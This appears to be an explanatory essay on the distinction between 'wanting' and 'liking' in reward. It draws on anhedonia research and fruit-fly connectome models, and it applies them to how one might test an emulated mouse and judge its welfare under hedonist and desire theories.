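Depressed people seem to find sugar about as pleasant as healthy people do, which suggests that a general loss of pleasure in rewards is not why they work less. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, point out that most patients with anhedonia, whether from depression or schizophrenia, give sucrose essentially normal ratings. They suggest that these patients may undervalue rewards when they think about them but keep a basic capacity for pleasure. *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior* also reports no disturbance of sucrose preference in depressed patients, who tended to rate strong solutions as more pleasant but less intense than healthy people did.

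*Taste dysfunction as a predictor of depression in schizophrenia* pools four studies, with 222 participants, of how pleasant people find sucrose. Depressed people's ratings were about half a standard deviation lower than those of controls. The difference was not significant (p = 0.08), but the 95% interval ran from 1.11 standard deviations lower to 0.05 higher, which is compatible with almost no loss of pleasure or a large one. The results also varied between studies, so it would be premature to say that depression leaves the taste of sugar as pleasant as before.

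People who rate sugar normally may still have lost other pleasures. In *Olfactory markers for depression*, depressed patients rated pleasant odors lower than healthy people did, and these ratings improved after remission.

Measuring facial expressions can produce a different result from asking for ratings. *Factors Affecting Consumer Food Preferences* used face-reading software on 40 people with depression and 40 without. The depressed group's "happy" expressions in response to a sweet taste were 78% lower, but their ratings of it did not differ. Steiner had found the same mismatch in depressed patients. Depressed people may simply look less happy whatever they are tasting. Their "happy" expressions were also 57% lower for a sour taste and 72% lower for a salty one, so the software was probably detecting something broader than a weaker reaction to sweetness.

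Depressed people are less willing to work for rewards but rate sugar roughly normally, which suggests that "wanting" suffers more than felt pleasure. However, the EEfRT offers money while the taste tests offer sugar, and the two sets of results mostly come from different people. A patient who works little for money and enjoys sugar might still work normally for sugar. A better test would measure effort and pleasure for the same reward in the same patients, as Korb and colleagues did in healthy volunteers.

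### Reluctance to accept any offer

The hard task always offers more money for more work, so a low score on the EEfRT, like a low breakpoint in a rat, could come from caring less about the reward or minding the work more. Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, also note that most earlier studies included patients on antidepressants, which can dampen the brain's response to rewards. Because everyone must make the same number of presses, the hard task is more difficult for some people than for others.

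Valton and colleagues used a different task, in which a person sees a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples and decides whether to squeeze a grip sensor for them. The required squeeze is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of that person's maximum, and a strong enough squeeze always earns the apples. Each combination of reward and effort appears five times, making 80 offers. Because reward and effort vary separately, a model can estimate a person's sensitivity to each.

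They compared 70 models. The best one had a term for reward, two for effort and one for a general tendency to accept. In simplified form, with *R* for the apples and *E* for the effort, the chance of accepting an offer is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(K + aR - bE)}}$$

Here *a* is sensitivity to reward, *b* is sensitivity to effort, and *K* is the acceptance bias, which raises or lowers the appeal of every offer by the same amount. (The full model also has a term for effort squared, since the last bit of effort can be disproportionately unpleasant.) Here are three invented people who each get an offer of 6 apples, with *a* = 0.25:

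| Person | *K* | *b* | Accepts at 20% effort | Accepts at 80% effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 4 | 85% | 33% |
| Generally reluctant | 0 | 4 | 67% | 15% |
| More sensitive to effort | 1 | 6 | 79% | 9% |

A generally reluctant person turns down many more easy offers than a healthy person does. An effort-sensitive person accepts almost as many easy offers as a healthy person but refuses most of the hard ones.

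The study included 41 people with current depression, 46 who had recovered, 36 healthy close relatives of depressed people and 57 healthy people without a family history. None was taking medication. The currently depressed and recovered groups accepted fewer offers than the other two, and their *K* was lower by 0.39 standard deviations (p = 0.005). Sensitivity to reward and sensitivity to effort did not differ significantly among the four groups, although Valton and colleagues had predicted that both would.

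This result depends partly on the relatives, who accepted more offers than any other group. The recovered group had a significantly lower *K* than the healthy people without a family history, but the currently depressed group did not. The study is therefore evidence that a general reluctance can exist without greater sensitivity to effort, but it is weaker evidence that this reluctance is typical of depression.

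The meaning of a low *K* is also unclear. Valton and colleagues suggest that people who have been depressed may be less confident that they can manage the squeeze, even though they succeeded as often as everyone else. They also acknowledge that the reluctance might extend to decisions that involve no effort. Every offer required at least 20% of maximum force, so we don't know whether participants would also turn down free apples. Adding free offers, as researchers do with rats, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

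### Effort, reward and a null result

In *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how the brain combines effort with reward. They screened 1,510 students and selected 40 with high scores on a scale of physical anhedonia and 40 with low scores. The students pressed a button with their little finger for small sums of money while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The number of presses required ranged from 10% to 90% of each student's maximum.

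The high-anhedonia group pressed as fast and as successfully as the others and rated the work as no more effortful, but their dislike of it increased more steeply as the requirement rose. They also rated their own performance lower, which fits Valton and colleagues' suggestion about confidence.

The groups' brain activity differed in two ways. A brain response to winning money (the feedback-P3) got smaller the harder people had worked for it, but only in the low-anhedonia group. In a second task, students chose between a small sum for no effort and a larger sum for some effort. When the effort was high, a larger reward reduced a brain rhythm linked to difficult decisions, again only in the low-anhedonia group. Wang and colleagues conclude that people with anhedonia have trouble weighing effort against reward.

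In the choice task, rising effort appeared to deter the high-anhedonia group less than it deterred the others. Wang and colleagues infer that such people might work hard for little return, whereas EEfRT studies usually find that they make too little effort. The students had no current psychiatric disorder, so patients may differ. Anhedonia may also reduce effort through different processes in different people.

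Some studies find no reduction. Slaney, Perkins and colleagues (2023), in *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation*, used a joystick runway task, which measures how much force a person puts on a joystick to win a reward. People with high and low anhedonia both pushed harder for bigger rewards, with no evidence of a difference between them. The participants were not patients, and Slaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with depression squeezed a handgrip less hard for money than healthy people did. They also cite a human progressive-ratio task on which depressed people had a lower breakpoint, though that task required mental effort.

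Sabherwal and colleagues think the joystick result suggests that the EEfRT may be the more useful tool. This reasoning is circular if the only evidence that the EEfRT is better is that it found the expected difference. Choosing whether to take on a hard task and deciding how hard to push once it has begun may also be separate processes, and anhedonia might affect only the initial choice.

### Unseen faces and a drink

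In Korb and colleagues' experiment, a drug changed people's facial reactions without changing their reports. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tried to produce a positive or negative reaction that people would not feel. Berridge uses this experiment to argue that "liking" can be unconscious.

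In the first of two studies, 39 students judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each neutral face they could see, a happy, neutral or angry one appeared for 16 milliseconds. When the researchers later asked them to pick out the hidden faces, they were right 51.6% of the time, which is close to guessing. After eight such trials, the students rated their mood and poured themselves as much of a lemon-lime drink as they wanted, in either order. For students one standard deviation thirstier than average, the researchers estimated these results:

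| | Angry faces | Neutral faces | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink poured (ml) | 37 | 58 | 79 |
| Drink consumed (ml) | 12 | 29 | 46 |
| Mood (−5 to +5) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The small differences in mood were not significant and were in the opposite direction to the differences in drinking, so a slight lift in mood is unlikely to explain the extra drinking. The faces had no significant effect on students who weren't thirsty.

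In the second study, 29 students took a single sip and then rated the drink. Among those who rated it straight after seeing the faces, thirsty students would pay 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted about another half cup after happy faces, but only another sip or two after angry ones. A 20-item mood questionnaire again showed no effect of the faces.

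But the faces did not change how delicious the students said the drink was. They did change how much of it the students poured, drank and wanted, and how much they would pay for it, which are all closer to "wanting" than to "liking". The faces might have increased "wanting" directly.

Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, argue that there was unconscious "liking" as well. They propose that the face sets off a hedonic reaction that the person doesn't feel but that affects how they treat the drink. There is some independent support for the first step. Winkielman and colleagues cite an experiment by Rotteveel and others in which people frowned more at neutral symbols after unseen angry faces than after unseen happy ones. But the drinking experiment didn't measure facial reactions. Its ratings of deliciousness didn't change, which we would expect whether "liking"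 changed without being felt or didn't change at all. Recording the students' faces as they sipped could have helped to show which happened.

The samples were also small, especially for the price result, which appeared only when students rated the drink before their mood. In both studies, the researchers later repeated the procedure with the opposite expression and found no significant effect. They suggest that the students had got used to the faces or that the first reaction was hard to reverse. Both explanations are plausible, but a larger replication would be more convincing. The studies are fairly good evidence that something can change how much people want a drink without changing their reported mood, and much weaker evidence for unfelt "liking".

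### Heath's patient B-19

In the 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brain of a young man known as B-19. One was in the region of the septum and the accumbens, which B-19 could stimulate by pressing a button. He pressed it voraciously and protested when the experimenters took it away. Textbooks often describe the electrode as a "pleasure electrode" that gave him intense pleasure.

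Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that B-19 found the stimulation pleasurable. They point out that nobody quotes him as saying it felt nice. It aroused him sexually without bringing him to orgasm, and made him want to engage in more sexual acts and press the button again. This could be "wanting" without much "liking", as in Berridge and Valenstein's rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

They see a similar pattern in a woman whom Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. She stimulated her brain through an electrode throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and family. The stimulation gave her erotic feelings and a strong urge to continue, but also anxiety and extreme thirst.

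Their reading of B-19 goes further than the evidence allows, though. Heath's report lists "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth" among the effects. This is Heath's summary, not a quotation from the patient, but it is some evidence of pleasure. The absence of an enthusiastic remark in a published report is weak evidence that B-19 felt no pleasure, and so is the absence of orgasm, because sexual arousal can be pleasant in itself. B-19 may have enjoyed the stimulation somewhat but "wanted" it far more than he enjoyed it. The number of presses doesn't measure the two separately. Ratings of how good each burst felt and how strongly he wanted another would have been much more informative.

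## Running the two tests on an emulated animal

Nobody has built an emulated mouse yet. Like a living mouse, it couldn't report how sugar tasted, so developers would have to watch its reactions and count its lever presses. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts the mouse brain at about 70 million neurons, while the largest piece anyone had densely mapped was a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000. The nearest working examples are fruit fly models, some of which respond to sugar with the first movement of feeding.

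### The fly model's feeding response

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of about 127,000 neurons from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a fly's brain and the synapses between them. Each model neuron has a voltage *v*, measured from its resting level, and an input *g*:

$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = g - v, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

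The time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses adds 0.275 mV to the *g* of the receiving neuron, or subtracts 0.275 mV if the synapse is inhibitory. The receiving neuron fires when its *v* reaches 7 mV. One synapse therefore raises *v* by at most 0.043 mV, so a resting neuron needs input from roughly 160 synapses at once to fire. All the neurons share these settings and stay silent until the experimenter activates some of them, and nothing in the equations represents hunger.

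Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that sense sugar on the tip of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. This made a motor neuron called MN9 fire, which in a living fly lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. With the sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz, MN9 responded in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only 1 of 100, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring. Adding bitter input suppressed MN9's response, as bitterness does in living flies.

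In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that when the body touches virtual food, the program activates taste neurons in the brain model, runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, and uses the activity of a few output neurons to control the body for the next 15 milliseconds. Activity in MN9 makes the virtual fly feed.

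This resembles a taste reaction, since sugar produces a stereotyped mouth movement and bitterness suppresses it. But a rat in a taste reactivity test already has the sugar in its mouth, whereas a fly extends its proboscis toward the side where it tasted sugar, to reach the food. The movement is therefore partly an attempt to get food, which is closer to "wanting". MN9 controls only the first part of the movement. *Motor control of Drosophila feeding behavior* proposes that other motor neurons extend the rest of the proboscis, spread its lips to take in food and then retract it.

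A more serious problem is that the model's response can't change with the fly's needs, as a living fly's does. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2022) used light to activate single types of neuron in fed and hungry flies. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made hungry flies extend the proboscis more often than fed ones, but activating MN9 worked equally well in both. Hunger therefore acts early in the circuit, on the sensory neurons and on two of the neuron types that receive their signals.

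The same experiment on the 2024 model would give one result for the sugar neurons, because the model has no fed or hungry state. Eon Systems acknowledges that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing from its fly. A response to sugar that stays the same whatever the animal needs is weak evidence of "liking". (Even the living fly's response is an imperfect measure. Hunger makes its sugar-sensing neurons more sensitive, so a hungry fly may extend its proboscis more partly because the sugar tastes stronger.)

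### Newer fly models

Researchers have since built models from maps that include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Rachel Wilson, who worked on one of these maps, compared earlier maps to a "brain in a vat" (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*). A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026 (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*).

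Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the map that Wilson worked on into a network of 172,433 neurons, with the same neuron settings as the 2024 model. Sugar again activated MN9, but only weakly. MN9 fired at 1.9 Hz when the sugar neurons fired at 200 Hz, and not at all when they fired at 100 Hz or less. Strong bitter input nearly eliminated the response. Water produced no response, although a thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water.

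The sugar response was also sensitive to background noise. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a little random input, MN9's response fell to 0.35 Hz, too low to meet the criterion they had set in advance. Living brains are never silent, so a feeding response that appears only in a silent network may be a poor model of the real one. The weak response does not show anhedonia, though. The two models share their settings but come from maps of different flies, and a difference in the maps or in how the researchers processed them could explain it.

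Some of the newer models can learn, but only about odors. In flies, an odor activates a small share of the Kenyon cells, which pass signals to output neurons that promote approach or avoidance. Dopamine that arrives with the odor weakens the connections between the active Kenyon cells and the output neurons. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to their virtual fly, which then learned to turn away from an odor it had previously approached. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) added a similar rule to a brain model with no body. After 30 pairings of an odor with a simulated punishment, the response of the approach-promoting neurons to that odor fell from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz.

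Both models needed a correction to the smell circuit before they could learn about one particular odor. In Minnick and colleagues' network, with the connections as mapped, any odor activated about 68% of the Kenyon cells, compared with 5–10% in living flies, and different odors activated largely the same cells. To fix this, they had to reduce the output of one class of excitatory neuron to 15% of its mapped strength. Asis had the same problem with excitatory neurons in the same part of the brain, and solved it by making them inhibitory and strengthening another set of connections eightfold. An emulated animal that fails to learn which lever gives sugar might have a similar fault outside its reward circuits.

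Asis couldn't test learning from reward because sugar did not activate the dopamine neurons that signal reward. Christie and colleagues had earlier traced sweet taste to those neurons in the 2024 model, which keeps every connection. Asis dropped all connections of fewer than five synapses, which may have cut the link. An emulated mouse with the same fault might react normally to sugar in its mouth but never learn to work for it.

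### Taste reactivity in an emulated rodent

We can still only infer how either test would work on an emulated rodent, but taste reactivity would probably be easier to adapt. Instead of putting a tube in the cheek, developers could activate the nerves that carry taste from the mouth to the brainstem, then read the output of the motor neurons that move the tongue, jaw and face.

The input should copy recordings from the taste nerves of living rodents tasting sucrose, quinine, salt and water. Developers who choose firing rates by hand could easily create a false result. In Minnick and colleagues' fly, the feeding response would have seemed missing with sugar input at 100 Hz but present at 200 Hz.

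The motor output then has to move a virtual mouth in enough detail for a scorer to tell a lick from a gape. A gape lasts about 125 milliseconds, and Eon's virtual body exchanges signals with the brain every 15 milliseconds, which would allow only about eight updates per gape. The scorer can apply the usual rules to the animated face without knowing which solution the emulation received. The test needs quinine as well as sugar, because if sugar produces no licks and quinine produces no gapes, the likely fault is in the input or the mouth.

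Unlike with a living animal, the experimenter can save an emulation's state and give each solution to an identical copy, so one taste can't affect the reaction to the next. But twenty runs of the same emulation only measure how consistently it reacts, not how much mice differ from one another. Asis reports no p-values because all its runs came from one simulated brain with different random noise.

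A working brainstem could still produce normal taste reactions when the forebrain is broken, as it does in decerebrate rats. This risk may be greater in emulations than in animals, because the route from taste nerves to mouth muscles is short and developers might get it right long before they model opioid signalling in the ventral pallidum. In the fly models, the path from sugar to the motor neuron MN9 already works, although much of what normally regulates it is missing.

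The remedy is the check that Berridge and Robinson used on their dopamine-depleted rats, which was to see whether a change in the taste's value changed the reaction. Several versions would be useful:

| Change | Solution to test | Expected result in a healthy rodent | What the emulation must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of sodium | Very strong salt | Hedonic reactions replace gapes | Hormonal signals of the shortage, and brain cells that respond to them |
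| Illness after a new sweet taste | The same sweet taste | Gapes replace hedonic reactions | Signals of nausea, and synapses that can change |
| Fullness | Sucrose | Fewer hedonic reactions, no more gapes | Signals from the gut |
| A long fast | Sucrose mixed with quinine | More hedonic reactions | Signals of low energy |

If the reactions don't change, the problem may be in the forebrain, or the virtual body may have failed to send the signal. Developers should first confirm that the signal reaches the brain regions that normally respond to it.

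If the reactions do change, the cause matters. A developer could write a rule that doubles the sugar signal whenever the emulation is hungry, and the emulation would pass the hunger check because of that rule. The result is much better evidence if the change comes from modelled hormones and circuits that nobody adjusted to produce it. Writing down the criteria beforehand also helps. Minnick and colleagues did this for their fly, and predicted that bitterness would fail to suppress the sugar response. Bitterness did suppress it, so they clearly hadn't tuned the model to get that result.

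The developers could also run a more direct test by cutting every connection between the forebrain and the brainstem in one copy of the emulation, then pairing a new taste with illness in both the cut copy and an intact one. If the intact copy learns to reject the taste and the cut copy, like a decerebrate rat, does not, the forebrain is influencing the mouth movements. If both learn, the developers have probably put the learning in the wrong part of the brain. Testing the effect of fullness instead would be less informative, because an isolated brainstem can respond to a full gut.

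### What an effort task requires

A progressive-ratio schedule requires emulating far more of the animal. The emulation needs a body that can press a lever, a reason to stop pressing, and a brain that weighs the reward against the effort.

Pressing uses a living mouse's energy, tires its muscles and takes time. In a virtual chamber, a physics program calculates the movement, and the 95th press is as easy as the first unless the developers model fatigue and energy use and send signals of both to the brain. Without those signals, an emulation might press until it was full or the session ended, and its high breakpoint would not be a sign of strong "wanting".

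Making the work too effortful causes the opposite error. Under the simple rule used earlier, making each press five times as strong a deterrent lowers the breakpoint from 95 to 20, and so does cutting the pull of the pellet to a fifth. A very slow body could also lower the breakpoint. Developers should therefore use separate measurements, such as how living mice slow down over a long bout of pressing, to set how strongly the work deters the emulated animal before they look at any breakpoint.

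The emulated brain needs realistic dopamine signals. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how much dopamine they release, how long it lingers or how strongly the receiving cells respond. If the developers left dopamine release out, the emulation would probably press little. This would be a real loss of "wanting", but because its cause would be an engineering omission, it would be no reason to suspect anything like a low mood. Faults in other signals could also reduce pressing. Mice with the 22q11.2 deletion pressed less partly because of excess acetylcholine in the dorsal striatum.

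The emulation also needs plasticity, meaning synapses that change with experience. Developers might try to do without it by scanning a mouse that had already learned to press for sugar. With fixed synapses, the emulation might still press for sugar, but if the sugar no longer produced any hedonic reaction, it could not learn to expect less from it. It might then press as eagerly as before, which could hide the loss of "liking".

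If the emulation runs at a hundredth of real speed, a one-minute taste test takes 100 minutes and a 30-minute lever session takes 50 hours. Experimenters must also measure their time limits in simulated time. If they ended a session after 20 real minutes without a pellet, the emulated mouse would have had only 12 seconds to earn one.

### The digital sphinx

Developers often don't know how activity in motor neurons should translate into movement, so they commonly insert an artificial neural network between brain and body and train it until the body moves like a real animal. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed how misleading the result can be.

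Researchers connected the connectome of a nematode worm, a legless animal with 302 neurons, to a virtual fly. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only this network, rewarding it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies, and the virtual fly walked realistically.

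Brunton and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that a randomly connected brain would have done just as well, because all the learning took place in the trained network. One reviewer whose comments accompany *The digital sphinx* asked them to try a random network and a shuffled version of the worm's. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network may have reused a real rhythm from the worm's brain, and that behavior without a simple rhythm might be harder to produce this way. These criticisms are fair, but they don't weaken the main warning that realistic movement is not evidence of a realistic brain model if something between the brain and the body has learned to produce the movement.

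The problem also arises in examples that weren't meant to be absurd. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the fly's connectome as the structure of a network that learned to control a virtual body. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined popular demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's connectome, and found that most of those with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly brain plays a video game, said that it had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

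Eon's fly walks with trained controllers too. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agrees that the emulation isn't a full copy of a fly. Turaga's objection applies less to the feeding signal, because MN9 responded to sugar in the brain model before anyone attached a body, and it rarely responded when the connections were shuffled.

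An emulated mouse can pass both tests if its controller has learned to imitate healthy mice. Licking is rhythmic and lever pressing is repetitive, which makes them easier to imitate. If developers trained the controller on videos of healthy mice licking sugar, the emulation might show perfect hedonic reactions even if the hotspots in its brain did nothing. A controller trained on mice working on a progressive-ratio schedule might likewise keep pressing for about as long as they did.

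To avoid this, developers could train the controller only on other behavior, such as walking and grooming, and stop training it before either test. They should then repeat the tests with a shuffled brain, which needs its own controller with the same amount of training. Otherwise, it might fail only because it didn't match a controller built for the original. If both versions lick at sugar and gape at quinine, the reactions are weak evidence about the brain. In a comparable control, Minnick and colleagues' fly reached 95% of the odor sources in its virtual arenas without any training, while a version with rewired connections reached 18%.

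### Expected results for different faults

The table gives the most likely results for each fault on its own. Real faults could be partial or occur together.

| Fault | Breakpoint | Reactions to sugar in the mouth | Choice between free sugar and free chow | Response to a familiar sugar cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost "wanting" | Low, usually from the first session | Normal, and they change with bodily state | Usually still prefers sugar | Weak |
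| Lost "liking" | May start normal and fall with experience | Few hedonic reactions, but normal gapes at quinine | Preference for sugar may fade | May start normal and fade |
| Motor error | Low for every reward | Normal, unless the error affects the mouth | Prefers sugar if it can reach both | Slow or clumsy approach |
| Cost of work set too high | Low, but normal pressing when each pellet takes one press | Normal | Prefers sugar | Normal if approaching takes little work |
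| Learning failure | Low on a new task, perhaps normal on one learned before the scan | Normal, but illness doesn't change them | Poor if it must learn where each food is | Normal for old cues, none for new ones |

A loss of "liking" might look different if the fault is in the rear of the ventral pallidum, where damage makes rats gape at sugar. An emulation that gaped at sugar would probably refuse it from the start.

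Lost "wanting" and excessive effort are the hardest problems to tell apart. The cue test helps, because a cue should still attract an animal whose only problem is that pressing is too hard. Developers can also measure the effort directly by comparing the energy use and fatigue from each virtual press with measurements from living mice.

### An emulated mouse that stops at 20 presses

Suppose an emulated mouse reaches a breakpoint of 95, as the living mouse did before the scan. The developers then release a version with more detailed synapses and muscles, and the emulated mouse's breakpoint drops to 20. The developers want to know what went wrong.

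They should begin with faults that would make later tests hard to interpret:

1. **Repeat the session.** Run both versions many times with different random noise, to make sure that the drop isn't a chance result.
2. **Exchange the bodies.** Put the old brain in the new body and the new brain in the old body. If the low breakpoint goes with the body, look for a motor or cost error. Then check that the new version presses at a normal speed when each pellet takes one press.
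3. **Test taste reactions.** Activate the taste nerves with sucrose, quinine and water signals. Also watch the mouse's face as it eats a pellet in the chamber, because the virtual mouth may not be passing the taste to the nerves.
4. **Change the taste's value.** Repeat the taste test during a shortage of sodium and after illness, to check that the forebrain still affects the reactions.
5. **Test learning.** Count how many pairings with illness it takes before the mouse gapes at a sweet taste, and train it to tell a new sugar cue from a cue for nothing.
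6. **Offer free food.** Give it sugar and chow side by side, with no lever.
7. **Present a familiar cue.** Play a sound that the living mouse had learned to associate with sugar, without delivering any sugar, and see how often the emulation approaches.

Here are invented results for the two versions:

| Check | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint in the old body | 95 | 20 |
| Breakpoint in the new body | 95 | 20 |
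| Presses per second, at one press per pellet | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Hedonic reactions to sucrose | 24 | 23 |
| Aversive reactions to quinine | 18 | 18 |
| Hedonic reactions to strong salt, before and after sodium shortage | 1 and 15 | 1 and 14 |
| Pairings with illness before it gapes at a sweet taste | 2 | 2 |
| Sugar's share of free food | 85% | 83% |
| Approaches to a familiar sugar cue, out of 20 | 17 | 6 |

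The breakpoint is low with the new brain in either body, so the new muscles are not the cause. The mouse can press and learn. Its reactions to sugar are normal and its reactions to salt change with its needs, so a loss of "liking" is unlikely. But a cue that used to attract it now rarely does. The best explanation is a loss of "wanting".

If the old brain had also stopped at 20 in the new body, the developers should have first checked how much effort each press took. Eight hedonic reactions to sucrose and 18 aversive reactions to quinine would have suggested a loss of "liking". If the mouse had approached the cue 17 times, the new brain might have been as attracted to sugar as before but more easily deterred by effort. Swapping the bodies wouldn't have revealed this, because the extra sensitivity to effort would have been in the brain.

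The developers can then look for the cause and test it by repairing it. Suppose they find the new synapses release only 40% as much dopamine in the accumbens as the old ones. They restore normal release in one copy and leave another unchanged. If low dopamine release caused the loss of "wanting", the repaired copy should approach the cue and work for sugar about as much as the old version, with no change in its taste reactions.

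The developers should correct the release to the level measured in living mice. Simply raising it until the breakpoint returns to 95 could hide a different fault. If the breakpoint stays low at the correct level, the new version has another fault, and they should compare the remaining changes between the two versions one at a time.

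## Which loss matters morally

An emulated mouse that has lost "wanting" may still lick at sugar, and one that has lost "liking" may still press a lever for it. To decide which is worse off, we need a view of welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one living it. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the individual gets what it wants. (Other philosophers list several goods, such as knowledge and friendship. Their lists often include pleasure or satisfied desires, so their verdict depends on the list.)

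An animal can have both components, only "liking", only "wanting", or neither. The theories are easiest to compare if we first assume that the animal is conscious and that it feels pleasure when it shows hedonic reactions. Both assumptions are open to doubt, especially for an emulation.

### Hedonism and the four profiles

For a hedonist, "liking" matters because of the pleasure that comes with it, and "wanting" matters mainly because it leads the animal to things it enjoys. Here is an invented example in which each pellet gives a mouse 3 units of pleasure, and the work of earning it is unpleasant enough to take away 1:

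| Profile | Pellets | Pleasure from sugar | Unpleasantness of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 15 | 45 | 15 | +30 |
| "Wanting" lost | 4 | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| "Wanting" lost, but someone puts the sugar in its mouth | 15 | 45 | 0 | +45 |
| "Liking" lost | 15 | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| Both lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A caretaker can make up for lost "wanting" by supplying the reward, but not for lost "liking", because the animal wouldn't enjoy the reward however much it got. Berridge and Robinson's dopamine-depleted rats ignored the food in their cages, so the caretaker might have to put it in the animal's mouth. Supplying a reward this directly is possible with sugar but much harder with play or company.

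The example probably also makes the passive mouse seem better off than it is. Carruthers's *Pleasure and Desire* distinguishes the pleasure of having something from the pleasure of anticipating it, and an animal without "wanting" may have little to anticipate. Work can be rewarding too. Franks's *What do animals want?* (2019) describes decades of research on "contrafreeloading", in which animals of many species work for food they could have for free. If the mouse enjoys earning its sugar, feeding the mouse directly doesn't restore everything it has lost.

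### What counts as a desire

The simplest version of the rival theory, given in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, is that getting what you want is good in itself and not getting it is bad in itself. Most desire theorists add that stronger desires count for more.

If "wanting" is the kind of desire that desire theorists mean, then losing it is worse than losing "liking", which reverses the hedonist's ranking. On their view, a mouse that works eagerly for sugar it doesn't enjoy is doing well as long as the sugar keeps coming, while a mouse that has lost "wanting" gains nothing from sugar in its mouth, however much it enjoys the taste.

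Many desire theorists would reject this result. According to *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, they count only "genuine" desires, so satisfying a compulsion doesn't automatically make someone better off. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, discusses two examples of the problem. In Derek Parfit's, someone injects you with an addictive drug and promises you ample supplies. Every morning you wake with a strong desire for another injection, and you satisfy it at once. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful. On the simplest desire theory, that person has done you a great favor, because you now satisfy thousands of extra desires. In Warren Quinn's example, a man has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though not in order to hear anything, and it is hard to see how doing so benefits him.

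Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of "desire". In the behavioral sense, people want whatever they voluntarily try to bring about. In the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, they want only what appeals to them, and they tend to view it with pleasure or enthusiasm. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza for a friend because it seems the right thing to do. In the behavioral sense, you want to leave it, but only eating it appeals to you. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction counts toward welfare, which explains why leaving the slice is a sacrifice. On this view, Parfit's addict and Quinn's radio man gain nothing if the drug and the radios don't appeal to them.

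Berridge's "wanting" doesn't fit neatly into either behavioral desire or genuine attraction. It isn't behavioral desire, because a recovering addict can "want" a drug intensely and still refuse it. It could be genuine attraction in some cases, since Heathwood treats a smoker's cravings as genuine, and a rat that approaches a sugar lever and nibbles it looks enthusiastic.

Heathwood suggests a test for genuine attraction, although the paper's argument doesn't depend on it. If you are genuinely attracted to something and believe you have it, you take pleasure in it. A rat that "wants" sugar, has it in its mouth and shows no sign of enjoying it seems to fail this test. But the rat might be pleased to have the sugar without enjoying the taste, and its taste reactions wouldn't show that. If the rat does fail, "wanting" alone is not the kind of desire that makes a life go better.

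### Whether losing a desire is a harm

Even if "wanting" matters morally, it isn't obvious that losing it harms an animal, because the animal is left with no unsatisfied desire for sugar.

*Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* (Pallies, 2022) distinguishes attraction from aversion, with indifference as the baseline. If an individual is indifferent to an outcome, that outcome makes no difference to its welfare. On this view, getting what attracts you is good but missing it is not bad, while getting what you are averse to is bad but avoiding it is not good. Most of us would hate to be covered in ants, for example, but we don't benefit every time we walk to work without that happening.

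The table applies this to a mouse whose desire for sugar has a strength of 5:

| The mouse's attitude | Sugar available | No sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Desire, on the simplest theory | +5 | −5 |
| Attraction to sugar | +5 | 0 |
| Aversion to going without sugar | 0 | −5 |
| Indifference, after losing the desire | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that loses its attraction to sugar is worse off than before only if it would have got the sugar. Even then, its welfare falls only to zero. If there is no sugar, the loss does not harm the mouse, and on the simplest theory it helps.

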